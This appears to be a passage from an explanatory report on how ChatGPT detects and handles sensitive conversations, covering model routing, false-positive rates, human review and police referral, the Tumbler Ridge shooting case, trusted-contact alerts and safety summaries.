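All of these results concern what a model writes in a sensitive conversation, not how often the router recognises one. The benefit to someone using GPT-4o depends on both. If the router sent half of the mental health conversations to the October model, and the ones it missed were similar to the ones it caught, undesired responses would fall by about 20%, half of the 39% reduction that the clinicians found.

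OpenAI gives no detection rates, but it explains in a footnote why detection is hard. To catch a useful share of very rare cases, the system has to tolerate false positives. About one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other messages, then out of a million messages it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

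A rate of 8% could be good enough for switching models, because a false alarm does little harm. It would be much worse for human review, because each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and exposes a private conversation to a stranger.

### What the human reviewers decide

In August 2025, OpenAI said it sent conversations to a small review team when it detected users planning to harm others. The reviewers could ban accounts, and the company might inform the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

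OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process in more detail:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag an account or a conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. The reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules or suggests that the user may commit violence, needs a more detailed review, or can be dismissed.
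3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. Users can appeal.
4. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using structured criteria.
5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI has not published the structured criteria.

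Conversations about self-harm can now reach human reviewers too. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Adults can nominate a person to be alerted, using a feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If software detects a serious concern, the user first sees a notice that ChatGPT may contact this person. A reviewer then decides whether to send the contact a short message with the general reason but no details of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour, which could be too long in an emergency, and the feature covers only people who have signed up for it.

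Many users disliked the idea of human review when they learned of it. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described people as "incensed" that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report them to the police. (OpenAI also has people read chats for a different purpose, to improve its models, as Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents.)

In its addendum and its posts on these safeguards, OpenAI gives no figures for:

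- the share of dangerous or distressed conversations that its detectors miss
- the share of flags that turn out to be false alarms
- the number of conversations that people review
- how often reviewers agree with each other, or how often an appeal succeeds
- the number of bans, police referrals and messages to trusted contacts, or what happened after them

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and human reviewers had examined it.

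OpenAI described what happened in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

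About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

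In a lawsuit filed in California in September, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police, that the company's leaders did not act, and that a warning could have prevented the attack, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Survivors and victims' families have brought separate suits. OpenAI has maintained that the account did not meet its threshold at the time. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

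No court has yet settled these claims. On 3 December, a federal judge ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI is challenging an order to produce documents in court, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports.

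According to the company, its software flagged the first account, and the disputed decision came from people applying a threshold. A better detector would not have changed that decision. The second account is closer to an accepted error, since the company says it did not find it until after the attack. It also shows that banning an account doesn't stop the person from opening another.

OpenAI has since changed the threshold. O'Leary writes that the criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time, and that the company would now refer the first account to the police. She dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", apparently before the shooting, but does not mention OpenAI re-examining accounts that reviewers had closed under the old rules.

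It is hard to judge whether the old threshold was unreasonable from one case, known because it ended in murder. If 1,000 flagged accounts contained similar material and one user went on to attack, referring them all would send the police to 999 people who would have hurt nobody. If there were only 20 such accounts, the case for referral would be much stronger. OpenAI knows how many similar accounts there were but has not released the number. It has argued that too many referrals also do harm, because officers who arrive unannounced could distress a young person. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, quotes that argument from a statement to the Globe and Mail.

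### The system in late 2026

Since October 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chats have run on GPT-6. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* assign GPT-6 Sol to most paid plans and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go users. It is unclear whether a distressed message from a Free user now goes to a stronger model. OpenAI's posts from April and May 2026 on violence and self-harm describe model training, monitoring and human review, but they don't mention the switch between models that OpenAI introduced in 2025.

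A question about medicine doses may look harmless unless the system knows what the same person wrote yesterday, so judging one message at a time can miss warning signs. To address this, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

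In internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a warning sign or miss a real warning sign, and OpenAI doesn't report how often either happens.
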